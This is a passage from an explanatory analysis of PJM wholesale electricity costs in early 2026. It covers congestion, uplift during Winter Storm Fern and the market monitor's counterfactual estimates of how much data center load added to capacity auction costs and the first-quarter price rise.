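The same kind of problem occurred in the day-ahead market. PJM runs that market's software twice, first to choose which plants will run and then to set prices. The first run normally applies a penalty of $30,000 per MWh for overloading a line, so the software will accept almost any cost to avoid it. On January 27, PJM (2026) announced that it was lowering this penalty to $2,000, the level already used in the second run, for six lines and other pieces of equipment, three of them at 500 kV. This equipment had made it hard for the software to find a valid solution. According to Monitoring Analytics' February slides, the average price in January was $163.50 in the first run and $148.80 in the second, which set the prices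 customers paid.

### Congestion

Penalty factors also help explain why congestion costs quadrupled to about $2 billion in the first quarter. Congestion is the difference between what customers pay for energy and what power plants receive for it. In the example, customers in the city at first pay $300 per MWh for 1,000 MW from outside, while the outside plants receive $40 per MWh, so congestion is $260,000 an hour. With the lowered limit, customers pay $2,040 per MWh for 990 MW from outside, the plants still receive $40, and congestion rises to $1.98 million an hour.

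PJM attributed 87 percent of January's congestion and 92 percent of February's to each month's ten most congested facilities. Prices sometimes varied widely across the region. On January 25, power cost between $400 and $700 per MWh in parts of PJM, while surplus wind power pushed prices in Illinois below zero.

The monitor wants customers to get all congestion revenue back, and it calculates that flaws in the market's design have cost them $6.8 billion of it since June 2011.

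### Why energy costs rose by more than the energy price

The energy component of the total cost of wholesale power rose by $42.90 per MWh, $7.53 more than the real-time price did. Higher uplift payments and larger congestion credits nearly offset each other.

Most of the $7.53 comes from the difference between day-ahead and real-time prices. In early 2025, buyers paid $0.80 more per MWh for day-ahead purchases than the average real-time price. In early 2026, they paid $7.49 more.

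The storm also explains this gap. During its ten days, day-ahead prices averaged $72 per MWh more than real-time prices. Spread over all the electricity used in the quarter, that comes to about $10 per MWh, which is more than the gap itself. In February, day-ahead prices were lower than real-time prices.

Demand was lower than expected during Fern. On January 27, PJM projected peaks of 144,400 MW for January 28, 145,300 MW for January 29 and 148,000 MW for January 30, according to PA Environment Daily's *PJM Continues Cold Weather Operations, Projects Breaking Winter Peak Demand Record* (2026). All three would have broken the winter record of 143,700 MW. Romero Luna found that demand stayed below 140,000 MW. According to PJM (2026), this was because temperatures were higher than forecast and schools and government offices stayed closed for longer. PJM's forecast does not determine how much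 power utilities buy a day ahead, but they were preparing for the same weather, and many probably bought expensive power they did not need.

### Uplift

Total uplift payments to power plants rose from $470.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $979.8 million in the first quarter of 2026. The ten days of Winter Storm Fern accounted for $805 million of the 2026 total. Cold weather also caused most of the 2025 total, about $400 million of which came from January.

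Uplift was so high because PJM ordered many plants to run before the day-ahead market had chosen them. In a letter to an association of retail suppliers that had complained about the cost, Mills (2026), the chair of PJM's board, defended these early orders as preparation for freezing conditions. The orders made outages less likely, but when demand fell short of the forecast, prices didn't cover some of the plants' costs, and customers had to pay the difference.

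The payments went to relatively few plants. In ComEd's zone in northern Illinois, 51 generating units received $247 million, or 31 percent of the total. The low prices in Illinois probably contributed to that. Ten units elsewhere received another $272 million.

The monitor traces the problem to weak requirements in the capacity market. A plant can sell capacity even if it takes 48 hours to start, cannot start below 10°F or has fuel for only 24 hours. PJM then has to start it early to be sure it will be available. The monitor proposed that PJM either accept the need for early starts and set clear rules for ordering them, or require plants that sell capacity to be able to start on the day-ahead market's schedule. Plants that cannot would have to be running already when PJM issues a cold weather alert.

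PJM prefers to change prices. In its August 2025 response to the monitor, it argued that high uplift can be a sign that energy and reserve prices are too low to reflect the cost of reliability. If prices were higher when operators take precautions, plants would earn more from the market and need less uplift.

Romero Luna estimated what that might have cost during Fern. If the price of reserves had been $200 per MW and the energy price had risen by $200 per MWh, payments to cover plants' losses would have fallen by about $0.3 billion, while energy costs would have risen by $5.9 billion. The estimate is rough because it assumes that energy and reserve prices rise by equal amounts and applies the increase to all electricity used in real time. Romero Luna said a more robust analysis would simulate the day-ahead market, which PJM is equipped to do.

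PJM's early scheduling of gas plants during Fern has also led to a legal dispute. Monongahela Power, a FirstEnergy utility, is trying to recover $145 million and contends that the scheduling may have broken PJM's own rules. *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power ‘fishing expedition’* (Howland, 2026) reported in October that PJM had asked FERC to dismiss the complaint.

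## How does the monitor estimate what data centers add to capacity costs?

PJM set the capacity price for early 2026 in a July 2024 auction, so Winter Storm Fern raised energy costs but did not affect capacity prices. The capacity price depended on a forecast of how much power customers would need. To estimate what data centers added, the monitor removes their load from the forecast, keeps everything else the same, and recalculates what the auction would have cost. Economists call this a counterfactual.

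The monitor starts from the actual auction and works in four steps:

1. It subtracts data center load from the forecast peak.
2. It recalculates how much capacity PJM needs. The requirement includes reserves, so the reserves for the data centers drop out too.
3. It matches the same offers against the lower demand, which gives new prices and quantities.
4. It multiplies prices by quantities for the whole delivery year and compares the result with the actual total.

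In the auction for 2027/2028, for example, PJM accepted 134,478.1 MW at $333.44 per MW-day. Over the 366 days of that delivery year, that capacity costs $16.41 billion. The monitor's figures imply a cost of $9.91 billion without data centers. The difference, $6.50 billion, is the monitor's estimate of what data centers added.

The monitor changes only the load and keeps everything else as it was, including the sellers' offers. In June 2025, Monitoring Analytics described its first estimate as the effect of data center load "by itself", "holding aside all other issues". It uses the same approach to test other features of the auctions. In a reply to New Jersey legislators, PJM (2025) quotes a rerun in which the monitor added offers from plants that the rules had exempted from taking part. If "everything else had remained the same", the auction for 2025/2026 would have bought 1,444.3 MW more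 capacity, an increase of 1.1 percent. This approach does not test whether sellers would have made the same offers in a different market.

The monitor publishes these reruns in batches. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) contained the second set for that auction, and Part F (2025) tested the price cap and floor that PJM had agreed with Pennsylvania's governor. Part G, in June 2025, covered data centers, and its main result is scenario 88. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, reported that the monitor wanted the results to inform decisions about the next auction, then about a month away, and did not mean them as a forecast of that auction.

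The monitor covered data centers in Part A of its analysis for each of the next two auctions, published in October 2025 for 2026/2027 and in January 2026 for 2027/2028. Its estimate for 2028/2029 came out in July 2026, within days of the auction. Bowring, the monitor's head, gave the totals to Utility Dive and said the full analysis would follow in a few weeks.

### A small example

A small group of buyers can account for a large part of the cost because the most expensive offer accepted sets the price for everyone. Suppose sellers offer 100 MW of capacity at $30 per MW-day, 20 MW at $100 and 10 MW at $270. Buyers need 125 MW whatever the price, and 10 MW of that is for data centers.

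The auction has to accept half of the most expensive block, so the price is $270 and a day's capacity costs 125 × $270 = $33,750. Without the data centers, buyers need 115 MW. The second block is enough to meet that need, so the price is $100 and the cost is $11,500. The data centers make up 8 percent of the load, but by the monitor's method they account for $22,250, or 66 percent of the cost.

Most of that $22,250 is extra cost to the other buyers, who pay $31,050 for their 115 MW instead of $11,500. The remaining $2,700 is what the data centers pay for their own capacity. The monitor's estimates for PJM also include both amounts.

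The same data centers would have a much smaller effect in a market with more spare capacity. If the other buyers needed only 105 MW, the price would be $100 with or without the data centers. The total cost would be $11,500 with them and $10,500 without them, so the data centers would account for $1,000, or about 9 percent. The monitor's method therefore measures the effect of data centers given the market's existing plants and other demand.

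Unlike the example, PJM's real auction has a demand curve that slopes down. Removing load moves the whole curve to the left, and the price falls to where the shifted curve meets the offers.

### The load that the monitor removes

PJM's forecast contains two kinds of data center load. The load the monitor calls "embedded" comes from data centers that were already running and therefore appear in PJM's records of past demand. The load "above embedded" comes from new data centers and from growth at existing ones.

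For its recent forecasts, PJM has tracked data center load separately from other demand. Slides from PJM (2026) show a history of existing data center load and a forecast of demand excluding data centers. PJM asks utilities each July for information about large new loads and receives it in early September. It reviews the information during the fall and publishes the forecast in January.

PJM's *Large Load Adjustment Requests Summary* (2025) describes how PJM screened the requests for its 2026 forecast, which it used in the auction for 2028/2029. PJM labeled projects with service or construction commitments "firm" and let only those affect the capacity market. It assumed that a data center takes at least 36 months to go from opening to full demand, and it examined how much of its planned maximum each one would use.

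The next table shows how much data center load remained in the forecasts after these reviews. The totals and the load above embedded come from Monitoring Analytics' July 2026 slides. The embedded load is the difference between them, and the last column compares the total with PJM's forecast peak.

| Delivery year | PJM forecast used | All data center load, MW | Embedded, MW | Above embedded, MW | All data centers as share of forecast peak |
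|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 2024 | 7,927 | 3,273 | 4,654 | 5% |
| 2026/2027 | 2025 | 11,993 | 4,101 | 7,892 | 8% |
| 2027/2028 | 2025 | 17,071 | 4,053 | 13,018 | 10% |
| 2028/2029 | 2026 | 21,470 | 5,034 | 16,436 | 13% |

Data center load in the forecast nearly tripled over four auctions. Most of that load was growth PJM expected, since the embedded part was never more than about 5,000 MW.

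Demand from other customers hardly grew. Calpine Energy Solutions' *PJM's 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025), a notice from an electricity supplier to its customers, says the forecast peak rose by 5,250 MW from the previous auction and attributes 5,100 MW of this to data centers. For 2028/2029, the forecast peak rose by another 1,375 MW while data center load rose by 4,399 MW, so the forecast for everyone else must have fallen by about 3,000 MW. These figures support the monitor's statement in Part G that tight conditions in the capacity market did not come from "organic load growth" (ordinary growth in demand from homes and other businesses).

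### All data centers or only new load

The monitor ran one scenario without any data center load and another that removed only the data center load above the embedded amount. For 2027/2028, Utility Dive reported an effect on capacity costs of $6.5 billion for all data center load and $6.2 billion for the load above the embedded amount. Over the first three auctions, the totals were $23.1 billion and $21.3 billion, respectively.

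The scenario behind the $6.2 billion estimate removes both data centers that had not been built and growth at existing ones. Utility Dive described the figure as the cost of unbuilt data centers, which is slightly too narrow.

For 2027/2028, removing the embedded load as well lowered the cost by only another $0.3 billion, even though that load was 4,053 MW, almost a quarter of the total. The size of the shortage in that auction helps explain why the further reduction was so small.

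PJM needed 0.926 MW of unforced capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak, and it was 6,517 MW short. Removing the 13,018 MW of data center load above the embedded amount would lower the requirement by about 12,050 MW and turn the shortage into a surplus of about 5,500 MW. That would account for most of the fall in price. Removing only the embedded load would lower the requirement by about 3,750 MW, leaving PJM about 2,750 MW short, and the price would probably stay at its maximum.

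In that auction, the expected growth turned a surplus into a shortage. But if the forecast had included somewhat less growth, the auction would have been closer to balance, and the existing data centers could have had a large effect on the price.

In its October 2025 analysis, the monitor wrote that the uncertainty of forecasts of this growth "raises questions about the meaning of clearing a capacity auction based on those forecasts", Utility Dive reported. But the monitor's estimate does not depend on whether the data centers are ever built, because PJM bought capacity for the load in its forecast and customers pay the resulting price.

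### Reserves and zones

Because the capacity requirement includes reserves, removing data centers also frees the capacity that would have backed them up. The monitor likewise includes reserves at PJM's target margin when it states, in unforced capacity, how much new generation data centers need (Monitoring Analytics, 2026).

For 2025/2026, removing 7,927 MW from the forecast lowers the requirement by about 7,400 MW of unforced capacity. For 2028/2029, removing 21,470 MW lowers it by about 20,200 MW.

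How much data centers add to capacity costs also depends on where they are. In the auction for 2025/2026, PJM bought 135,684 MW of capacity, which would have cost $13.4 billion over the year at the main price of $269.92 per MW-day. Higher prices in the Baltimore and Dominion zones added $1.3 billion, bringing the total to $14.7 billion. Northern Virginia, in the Dominion zone, has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. Removing a megawatt of demand from that zone could therefore lower costs by more than removing one elsewhere.

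In the three auctions since then, every zone has cleared at the cap, so the actual total is one price multiplied by the capacity PJM bought. Prices can still differ between zones in the recalculated auctions.

### Results for the four auctions

The table gives the monitor's estimates of how much lower capacity costs would be without any data center load. Monitoring Analytics published the figures for 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 in its annual report. The costs without data centers are the actual costs minus these estimates.

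| Delivery year | Actual cost, $ billion | Cost without data centers, $ billion | Data center effect, $ billion | Increase over the cost without data centers | Share of actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 14.69 | 5.35 | 9.33 | 174.3% | 63.5% |
| 2026/2027 | 16.12 | 8.85 | 7.27 | 82.1% | 45.1% |
| 2027/2028 | 16.41 | 9.91 | 6.50 | 65.5% | 39.6% |
| 2028/2029 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 62% | 38.2% |
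| Total | 63.6 | 34.2 | 29.4 | 86% | 46.2% |

Data centers had their largest effect in the first auction, when the forecast included the least data center load. They made up 5 percent of the forecast peak but accounted for almost two thirds of the cost. This is close to the small example, where 8 percent of the load accounted for 66 percent of the cost.

Dividing the cost without data centers by the capacity that PJM actually bought gives a rough price for each recalculated auction. For 2025/2026, that price is about $108 per MW-day, compared with an actual average of about $297 across all zones. PJM probably would have bought less capacity with a lower requirement, which would raise the estimate by a few dollars.

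A price of $108 would still have been almost four times the $28.92 that most of PJM paid for 2024/2025. So by the monitor's method, capacity would have become much more expensive in June 2025 even without data centers. This is consistent with the July 2026 slides, in which Monitoring Analytics attributed only part of the rise to data centers.

### Two ways to state the percentage

The last two columns of the table compare the same added cost with different totals. For 2026/2027, data centers added $7.27 billion to a cost that would otherwise have been $8.85 billion, an increase of 82.1 percent. The $7.27 billion is 45.1 percent of the auction's actual cost of $16.12 billion.

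The increase is always larger than the share, and the gap widens as the effect grows. In the small example, data centers account for 66 percent of the cost but raise it by 193 percent. Only the increase can exceed 100 percent, and it has no upper limit. Dividing the share by one minus the share gives the increase. For 2028/2029, that is 0.382 / (1 − 0.382) = 0.618, or about 62 percent.

In coverage of that auction, Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reported that data centers had increased supply costs by more than 60 percent, while Utility Dive wrote that they were responsible for 38 percent of the charges. Both percentages describe the same $6.3 billion, so the difference does not mean that the monitor revised its estimate or that a reporter made a mistake.

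Both percentages also compare the cost of a single auction with and without data centers. They don't measure how much the cost rose from one year to the next.

All capacity in the three auctions cost a total of $47 billion, of which the monitor attributed $21.3 billion to data center load above the embedded amount. The headline of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) makes a different mistake by saying that forecasts of unbuilt data centers were costing customers the full $47 billion over three years.

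### How the price cap shrinks the estimates

Data center load in the forecast rose by 79 percent between the auctions for 2026/2027 and 2028/2029, from 11,993 to 21,470 MW. The monitor's estimate of what that load added to capacity costs fell from $7.27 billion to $6.3 billion. The price cap explains how the estimate could fall while the load grew.

Suppose the small example had a cap of $200 per MW-day. Sellers who want $270 drop out, so the auction buys 120 MW at $200 for $24,000 and falls 5 MW short. Without data centers, the cost is still $11,500. The cost added by data centers therefore falls from $22,250 to $12,500, or from 66 to 52 percent of the total, although their load is the same.

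If the data centers then double their load to 20 MW, the auction still buys 120 MW at $200, so the cost and the monitor's estimate stay the same. The shortage grows from 5 to 15 MW.

PJM was short of capacity in all three auctions under the price cap, by 209 MW for 2026/2027, 6,517 MW for 2027/2028 and 6,831 MW for 2028/2029. New supply did not keep up with forecast demand. For 2027/2028, Calpine Energy Solutions counted 774 MW of new plants and upgrades, about a seventh of the growth in the forecast peak. Once the price reached the cap, more data center load could not raise it further but could still make the system less reliable.

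The monitor calculated that without the price limits, the 2026/2027 auction would have cost $19.3 billion, 20 percent more than it did, and the 2027/2028 auction would have cost $26.3 billion.

PJM ran similar simulations, including one in its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). According to Calpine Energy Solutions, PJM found that the 2027/2028 price would have been $529.80 per MW-day instead of $333.44. This agrees well with the monitor's total of $26.3 billion, which would pay for about 135,800 MW at $529.80 per MW-day. That is 1 percent more than PJM bought, and a higher price would be expected to attract a little more supply.

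These totals allow a rough estimate of the data center effect without a cap. Suppose the limits made no difference to the auctions without data centers, whose costs were $8.85 billion and $9.91 billion. The effect for 2026/2027 would then be about $10.4 billion instead of $7.27 billion, and the effect for 2027/2028 would be about $16.4 billion instead of $6.50 billion. (The second figure matches the actual cost of that auction only by coincidence.)

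On this basis, data centers' share of the cost would have been 64 percent in the first auction, 54 percent in the second and 62 percent in the third. The published shares fell from 64 to 45 to 40 percent mostly because of the cap.

Even these larger estimates may be too low, because the agreement also set a price floor. The cap lowers the cost of the actual auction and the floor can raise the cost of the recalculated one, so both can shrink the difference between the two costs.

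The floor probably had such an effect for 2028/2029. Removing data centers from that auction turns the shortage of 6,831 MW into a surplus of about 13,400 MW, or roughly 10 percent of the reduced requirement. Without a floor, the price on PJM's demand curve reaches zero at a surplus of 6 percent. Yet by the monitor's figures, capacity would still have cost $10.1 billion, or about $200 per MW-day if PJM bought the same amount. That price would be hard to explain without the floor, although limited power lines into some zones may also have contributed.

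The 2025/2026 auction took place before PJM agreed to the cap and floor, so the $9.33 billion estimate for that auction is the only one of the four that they did not affect. It is also the one that applies to capacity costs in the first quarter of 2026.

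## How much of the first-quarter rise does the monitor's method assign to data centers?

The monitor's method assigns data centers about $10.80 per MWh, or about 18 percent, of the $58.75 rise in the cost of wholesale power in the first quarter of 2026. This is an estimate based on the monitor's auction results, not the monitor's own figure. Monitoring Analytics did not give a data center share in its slides or press release when it presented the first-quarter costs in April and May. In July and August it gave shares for longer periods, which can be used to test the estimate.

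### The auction behind the first-quarter charges

The capacity charges for January through March 2026 came from the 2025/2026 auction, held from July 17 to 23, 2024, according to Monitoring Analytics. When the monitor reran that auction without data centers, the cost was $9.33 billion lower.

The $13.8 billion in Bloomberg's coverage of the May report comes from the next two auctions. Dividing each auction's data center effect by the days in its delivery year shows when customers pay and how much:

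| Delivery year | Data center effect, $ billion | Customers pay from | Customers pay until | Effect per day, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 9.33 | June 1, 2025 | May 31, 2026 | 25.6 |
| 2026/2027 | 7.27 | June 1, 2026 | May 31, 2027 | 19.9 |
| 2027/2028 | 6.50 | June 1, 2027 | May 31, 2028 | 17.8 |

The second and third rows add up to the $13.8 billion. At $19.9 million a day, customers had paid about $1.2 billion of that total by the end of July 2026 and will have paid about $4.3 billion by the end of December. Monitoring Analytics wrote in its annual report that the impact "will be paid through May of 2028".

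The $13.8 billion therefore leaves out the auction with the largest data center effect, whose costs customers began paying in June 2025. According to *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices*, an announcement issued in Baltimore after the 2026/2027 auction, many Maryland households could expect slightly higher costs in that delivery year, on top of much larger increases the year before.

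### The calculation

The first quarter had 90 of the delivery year's 365 days, and customers used 213.2 million MWh:

$9.33 billion / 365 × 90 = $2.30 billion

$2.30 billion / 213.2 million MWh = $10.79 per MWh

Applying the same steps to the auction's whole cost tests whether an annual total can reasonably be spread over days. PJM's *2025/26 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024) puts that cost at $14.7 billion, which works out to $17.00 per MWh for the quarter. The monitor recorded $17.78, but its figure also covers utilities that arrange their own capacity outside the auction, which probably explains most of the gap.

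The $10.79 can produce very different percentages, depending on what it is compared with:

| Compared with | Amount, $/MWh | Data center effect as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of wholesale power | 136.53 | 8% |
| Rise in the total cost | 58.75 | 18% |
| Capacity cost | 17.78 | 61% |
| Rise in the capacity cost | 14.21 | 76% |

All four percentages are correct, but only the second is the answer to the question raised by the May headlines. Because data centers caused three quarters of the rise in capacity costs and wholesale power prices rose by 76 percent, readers could easily confuse the two figures.

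Subtracting $10.79 from the total leaves $125.74 per MWh, still 62 percent more than the $77.78 of a year earlier. Capacity would have cost about $7 per MWh instead of $17.78, but that would still have been roughly twice the $3.57 of early 2025.

### Testing the estimate on longer periods

The total cost for January through June was $114.50 per MWh. In July, Monitoring Analytics calculated that the cost would have been $103.40 without the effect of data center load on capacity costs. For January through July, its August figures were $116.53 with that effect and $106.05 without it. (One line on the August slide says "first six months", but the numbers are for seven.) Both calculations use the 2025/2026 auction for the months through May and the 2026/2027 auction from June onward.

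Doing the same by days gives $11.02 for the half-year, when customers used 404.7 million MWh:

(151 × $25.57 million + 30 × $19.92 million) / 404.7 million MWh = $11.02 per MWh

The monitor's published effect is $11.11. For the seven months, the daily method gives $10.43, compared with the monitor's $10.48. Both results are within 1 percent of the published figures.

The small difference comes from how the year is divided. If each month gets one twelfth of the annual effect, regardless of its length, the results match the monitor's to the cent:

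| Period in 2026 | By days, $/MWh | By twelfths, $/MWh | Monitor's figure, $/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 10.79 | 10.94 | |
| January–June | 11.02 | 11.11 | 11.11 |
| January–July | 10.43 | 10.48 | 10.48 |

Two exact matches make it very likely that the monitor used twelfths. The first-quarter effect would then be $10.94, or 18.6 percent of the rise instead of 18.4 percent. The daily version is closer to what customers owed, because PJM charges for capacity by the day and the first quarter is slightly shorter than a fourth of a year.

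The matches work only with the $9.33 billion and $7.27 billion figures, which cover all data center load, so the published shares must cover all of it too. MyChesCo attributed the half-year effect to "projected data center demand", which is too narrow because the effect also includes data centers that were already running. Utility Dive correctly described the seven-month figure as covering existing and forecast load.

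A simpler method matches the monitor's half-year figure less closely. It multiplies the capacity cost by data centers' share of the auction cost, which was 63.5 percent in the 2025/2026 auction. This assigns data centers $11.29 of the quarter's $17.78 capacity cost. For the half-year, using 45.1 percent for June, it gives about $11.80, which is 69 cents more than the monitor's figure.

The $11.11 is an increase of 10.7 percent from $103.40, but the monitor's July slides give that increase as 9.7 percent, which is the share of the actual total, $114.50. The August slides have the same wording, and there the share is 9.0 percent and the increase is 9.9 percent.

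Neither published share measures how much data centers contributed to the rise from 2025 to 2026. Their contribution to the first-quarter rise is easy to calculate because the high capacity prices had not begun a year earlier. For the longer periods, their effect in June and July 2025 must first be subtracted. It averages $1.94 per MWh over the first half of 2025 and $3.26 over the first seven months. Data centers then account for about 24 percent of the half-year rise of $38.34 and about 19 percent of the seven-month rise of $36.96.

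### January compared with March

The 18 percent is an average of three very different months. The next table shows the daily method's results for each month, in dollars per MWh, with the data center effect before June 2025 treated as zero.

| Month | Rise in total cost, 2025 to 2026 | Data center effect, 2025 | Data center effect, 2026 | Change in effect as share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
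| January | 99.66 | 0 | 9.97 | 10% |
| February | 49.35 | 0 | 10.32 | 21% |
| March | 19.01 | 0 | 12.32 | 65% |
| April | 20.85 | 0 | 13.03 | 62% |
| May | 29.93 | 0 | 12.77 | 43% |
| June | 4.16 | 10.68 | 8.47 | below zero |
| July | 28.56 | 9.55 | 7.54 | below zero |

The data center effect stayed at $25.6 million a day from January through March, so its share of the rise depended mostly on energy costs. That share was a tenth in January, the month of Winter Storm Fern, and almost two thirds in March.

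A headline attributing most of the rise to data centers would have been reasonable for March alone, at least by the monitor's method, but it was wrong for the quarter because January dominated the average.

From June 2026, both years in the comparison include a data center effect, and the later year's is smaller because the price cap limits how much data centers can add to the cost of the 2026/2027 auction. Data centers added about $2 per MWh less through the capacity market in July 2026 than in July 2025, while the total cost rose by $28.56. The effect is still large, but it no longer helps explain why power costs more than a year earlier.

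### What the estimate assumes

The 18 percent figure depends on the assumption that data centers had no effect on capacity costs in early 2025. The monitor's estimates start with the 2025/2026 auction, so there is no figure to subtract for the previous delivery year. Data centers were already operating in PJM then and probably raised capacity costs somewhat. Any such effect was already included in early 2025 costs, so subtracting it would reduce their contribution to the rise.

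The correction cannot be large, because capacity cost only $3.57 per MWh in early 2025. If data centers had accounted for 63.5 percent of that cost, as they did in the following auction, their effect would have been $2.27. Their contribution to the rise would then fall from $10.79 to $8.52, or about 15 percent of the rise. Even if they had caused the entire $3.57, they would still account for 12 percent. The real correction is probably closer to zero, because PJM had a reserve margin of 20.4 percent for 2024/2025, and extra load adds little to the cost when there is plenty of spare capacity.

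In another simplification, the monitor removes data centers' effect from the cost but still divides by all the megawatt-hours, including theirs. Without data centers, the remaining customers would share the cost over less electricity. If all 7,927 MW of data center load in the forecast for 2025/2026 had run around the clock, it would have used about 17 million MWh in the quarter, or 8 percent of the total. Excluding that electricity raises the capacity cost without data centers from $6.99 to $7.59 per MWh and lowers the data center effect to $10.19 per MWh, or 17 percent of the rise. Actual use was probably lower, so the real adjustment would be smaller.

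For the capacity market alone, 18 percent is close to the most that the monitor's method supports. The figure is an incomplete measure of data centers' effect on wholesale costs because it excludes any effect on energy and transmission costs, both of which Monitoring Analytics expects data centers to raise.

Energy and transmission together rose by $43.84 per MWh. Data centers would have to be responsible for another $18.59 per MWh, or 42 percent of the energy and transmission increase, to account for half of the first-quarter rise.

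## Did data centers also raise energy and transmission costs?

Data centers probably raised energy costs in the first quarter of 2026, mostly by adding to demand during Winter Storm Fern, but how much is uncertain. Transmission costs rose by only $0.94 per MWh, so data centers can't have added much to the year's increase through them.

In its March 2026 annual report, Monitoring Analytics wrote that large data center loads would affect other customers through "higher transmission costs, higher energy market prices and higher capacity market prices". That sentence describes future effects without giving amounts, and the monitor's July and August estimates cover only capacity costs.

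A data center that exists only in a forecast can raise the capacity price but not the energy price, which depends on actual load. PJM's forecast for 2025/2026 included 7,927 MW of data center load, more than half of which was growth above the level already included in past demand. Only the part of that growth running by January 2026 could affect energy costs that winter.

### How much did demand grow?

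Average load rose by 2,948 MW, or 3.1 percent, from 95,801 MW in the first quarter of 2025 to 98,749 MW a year later. The monitor does not divide this increase between data centers, weather and other causes, but its monthly figures give some indication. The table compares each month of 2026 with the same month of 2025. The load figures are the electricity totals that Monitoring Analytics published in April and August, divided by the hours in the month.

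| Month | Change in average load, MW | Change in load | Change in energy cost, $/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | +800 | +0.8% | +85.11 |
| February | +5,070 | +5.2% | +34.29 |
| March | +3,180 | +3.8% | +0.73 |
| April | +2,150 | +2.7% | +0.93 |
| May | +4,290 | +5.4% | +10.92 |
| June | −1,720 | −1.7% | −0.02 |
| July | −1,440 | −1.3% | +24.53 |

Energy costs rose most in January, when load was barely higher than a year earlier. In March, load grew by 3.8 percent, but energy cost only 73 cents more. In July, customers paid far more for electricity than a year earlier, although they used less. The monitor attributes $29.21 of July's average real-time price of $102.03 to fast start pricing, a rule that lets quick-starting plants include their start-up costs in the price.

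Growth in monthly load is a poor guide to growth in energy costs. The small increase in load in January 2026 doesn't by itself rule out a large data center effect, because a monthly average doesn't show the few hours when supply was tight. January 2025 was also cold, so the increase could combine strong data center growth with lower heating demand on the days outside the storm.

March is a better month for judging growth unrelated to cold weather. PJM reported that March 2026 was warmer than usual and that the need for heating and cooling was below its historic average, yet energy use was about average. Unless March 2025 was even milder, weather is unlikely to explain the extra 3,180 MW.

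Data centers run around the clock, so new ones should add about as much load at night as during the day. From January 1 through March 3, average load rose by 4,325 MW in off-peak hours (nights, weekends and holidays) but by only 1,196 MW in peak hours, according to the March slides from Monitoring Analytics. Data centers alone would not produce such a large difference.

Timing probably explains much of the difference. The ten days of Fern included two weekends, while the previous winter's highest demand came on a Wednesday. From January through late July, when the timing of one storm matters less, the increases were much closer, at 2,281 MW off-peak and 1,721 MW in peak hours. A new constant load would create roughly this pattern.

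Together, these clues suggest that constant load grew by roughly 1,000 to 3,000 MW from one winter to the next. Data centers are the most likely source, since PJM's forecasts show hardly any growth from other customers. But the range is a rough inference, and data center load could have grown more than the totals show if other demand fell.

### Why a constant load costs more on a tight day

The small example power system from the beginning has 500 MW of nuclear power at $10 per MWh, 400 MW of gas at $40 and 200 MW of oil at $150. A data center in this system always uses 50 MW.

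On a mild day, other customers use 700 MW. The gas plant sets the price at $40 with or without the data center, so the data center costs the others nothing. On a very cold day, they use 880 MW. Without the data center, gas is still enough and the price is $40. With it, demand reaches 930 MW, the oil plant has to run and the price rises to $150. The other customers now pay $132,000 for an hour's electricity instead of $35,200.

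If one hour in 50 is that tight, the data center raises the average price by $2.20 per MWh, even though it doesn't change the price in the other 49.

The example also shows how data centers can contribute to a price increase without growing. Suppose that last winter had no tight hours and that cold weather causes many this winter. The data center uses 50 MW in both winters but raises the price only this winter. If either the cold weather or the data center had been absent, the price would have stayed at $40. Because both were necessary, it makes little sense to divide the increase into shares that add up to 100 percent.

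PJM's real supply curve changes from day to day, as power plants fail and fuel becomes more or less expensive. The March slides list the hour of highest demand in each summer and winter since 2004. Some of those hours had similar loads and very different prices:

| Date | Load, MW | Real-time price, $/MWh |
|---|---|---|
| July 19, 2019 | 148,228 | 37.47 |
| July 16, 2024 | 148,890 | 384.56 |
| January 31, 2019 | 134,060 | 85.21 |
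| December 23, 2022 | 131,474 | 2,011.80 |
| January 17, 2024 | 130,293 | 103.66 |

The most expensive hour came during Winter Storm Elliott in 2022, when many plants had failed. Load was lower in that hour than in January 2019, when power cost less than a twentieth as much. An extra 1,000 MW of data centers would have raised the price far more during Elliott, but these figures don't show how much more.

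### What Winter Storm Fern adds to the question

Almost all of the first-quarter increase in the average energy price came from the ten days of Fern, so any large data center effect on that increase must have come from the same days.

Demand averaged a record 125,573 MW during the storm. If data centers were using the 7,927 MW in PJM's forecast, demand from everyone else averaged about 117,600 MW. That is slightly below the previous ten-day record of about 118,900 MW, which included some data centers. Data centers could therefore have raised demand from a high but familiar winter level to a record.

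They also use as much power at night as during the day, which is usually an advantage because power is cheaper at night. In January 2026, however, the average off-peak price was $127.59 per MWh, compared with $102.73 in peak hours, and off-peak power was more expensive in February too, according to the April slides from Monitoring Analytics.

Data centers may also have raised the price of gas. Typical gas plants would burn about 1.5 million MMBtu a day to supply the data centers' 7,927 MW around the clock. PJM's gas plants bought an average of 10.6 million MMBtu a day from January 24 through 31. If gas plants supplied all of the data centers' power, the data centers accounted for about 14 percent of those purchases, at a time when pipelines were full. Some of their power must have come from other fuels, and homes and businesses were competing for the same gas, so the effect on gas prices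 could be much smaller than that share suggests.

The monitor's breakdown of the energy price cannot separate these effects, because any cost that data centers caused would appear under fuel, penalty factors or another component.

How large would the effect have to be to change the overall picture? For data centers to account for half of the first-quarter rise, they would have to explain $18.59 per MWh in addition to their effect on capacity costs. If all of that came from the ten storm days, with 14 percent of the quarter's electricity, prices during the storm would have had to be about $133 per MWh lower without data centers:

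$18.59 / 0.14 = $133 per MWh

That is more than a third of the average day-ahead price of $362. Removing 7,927 MW would have cut demand by about 6 percent, so each 1 percent cut would have had to lower the price by about 6 percent. Prices can respond that strongly when supply is tight, but an average response that strong over all ten days, including the milder hours, is much less certain.

But demand was at a record, so the effect was probably well above zero. Most of it would come from data centers that were already running a year earlier, since constant load grew by only perhaps 1,000 to 3,000 MW.

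A better estimate would need the method the monitor uses for capacity. PJM or the monitor could rerun the market software without data center load, including the selection of plants for each day of the storm, and compare the prices. The selection matters because with lower demand PJM might have started fewer plants in advance, which would make the price drop smaller. The calculation would also need an assumption about gas prices.

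### Prices around Northern Virginia

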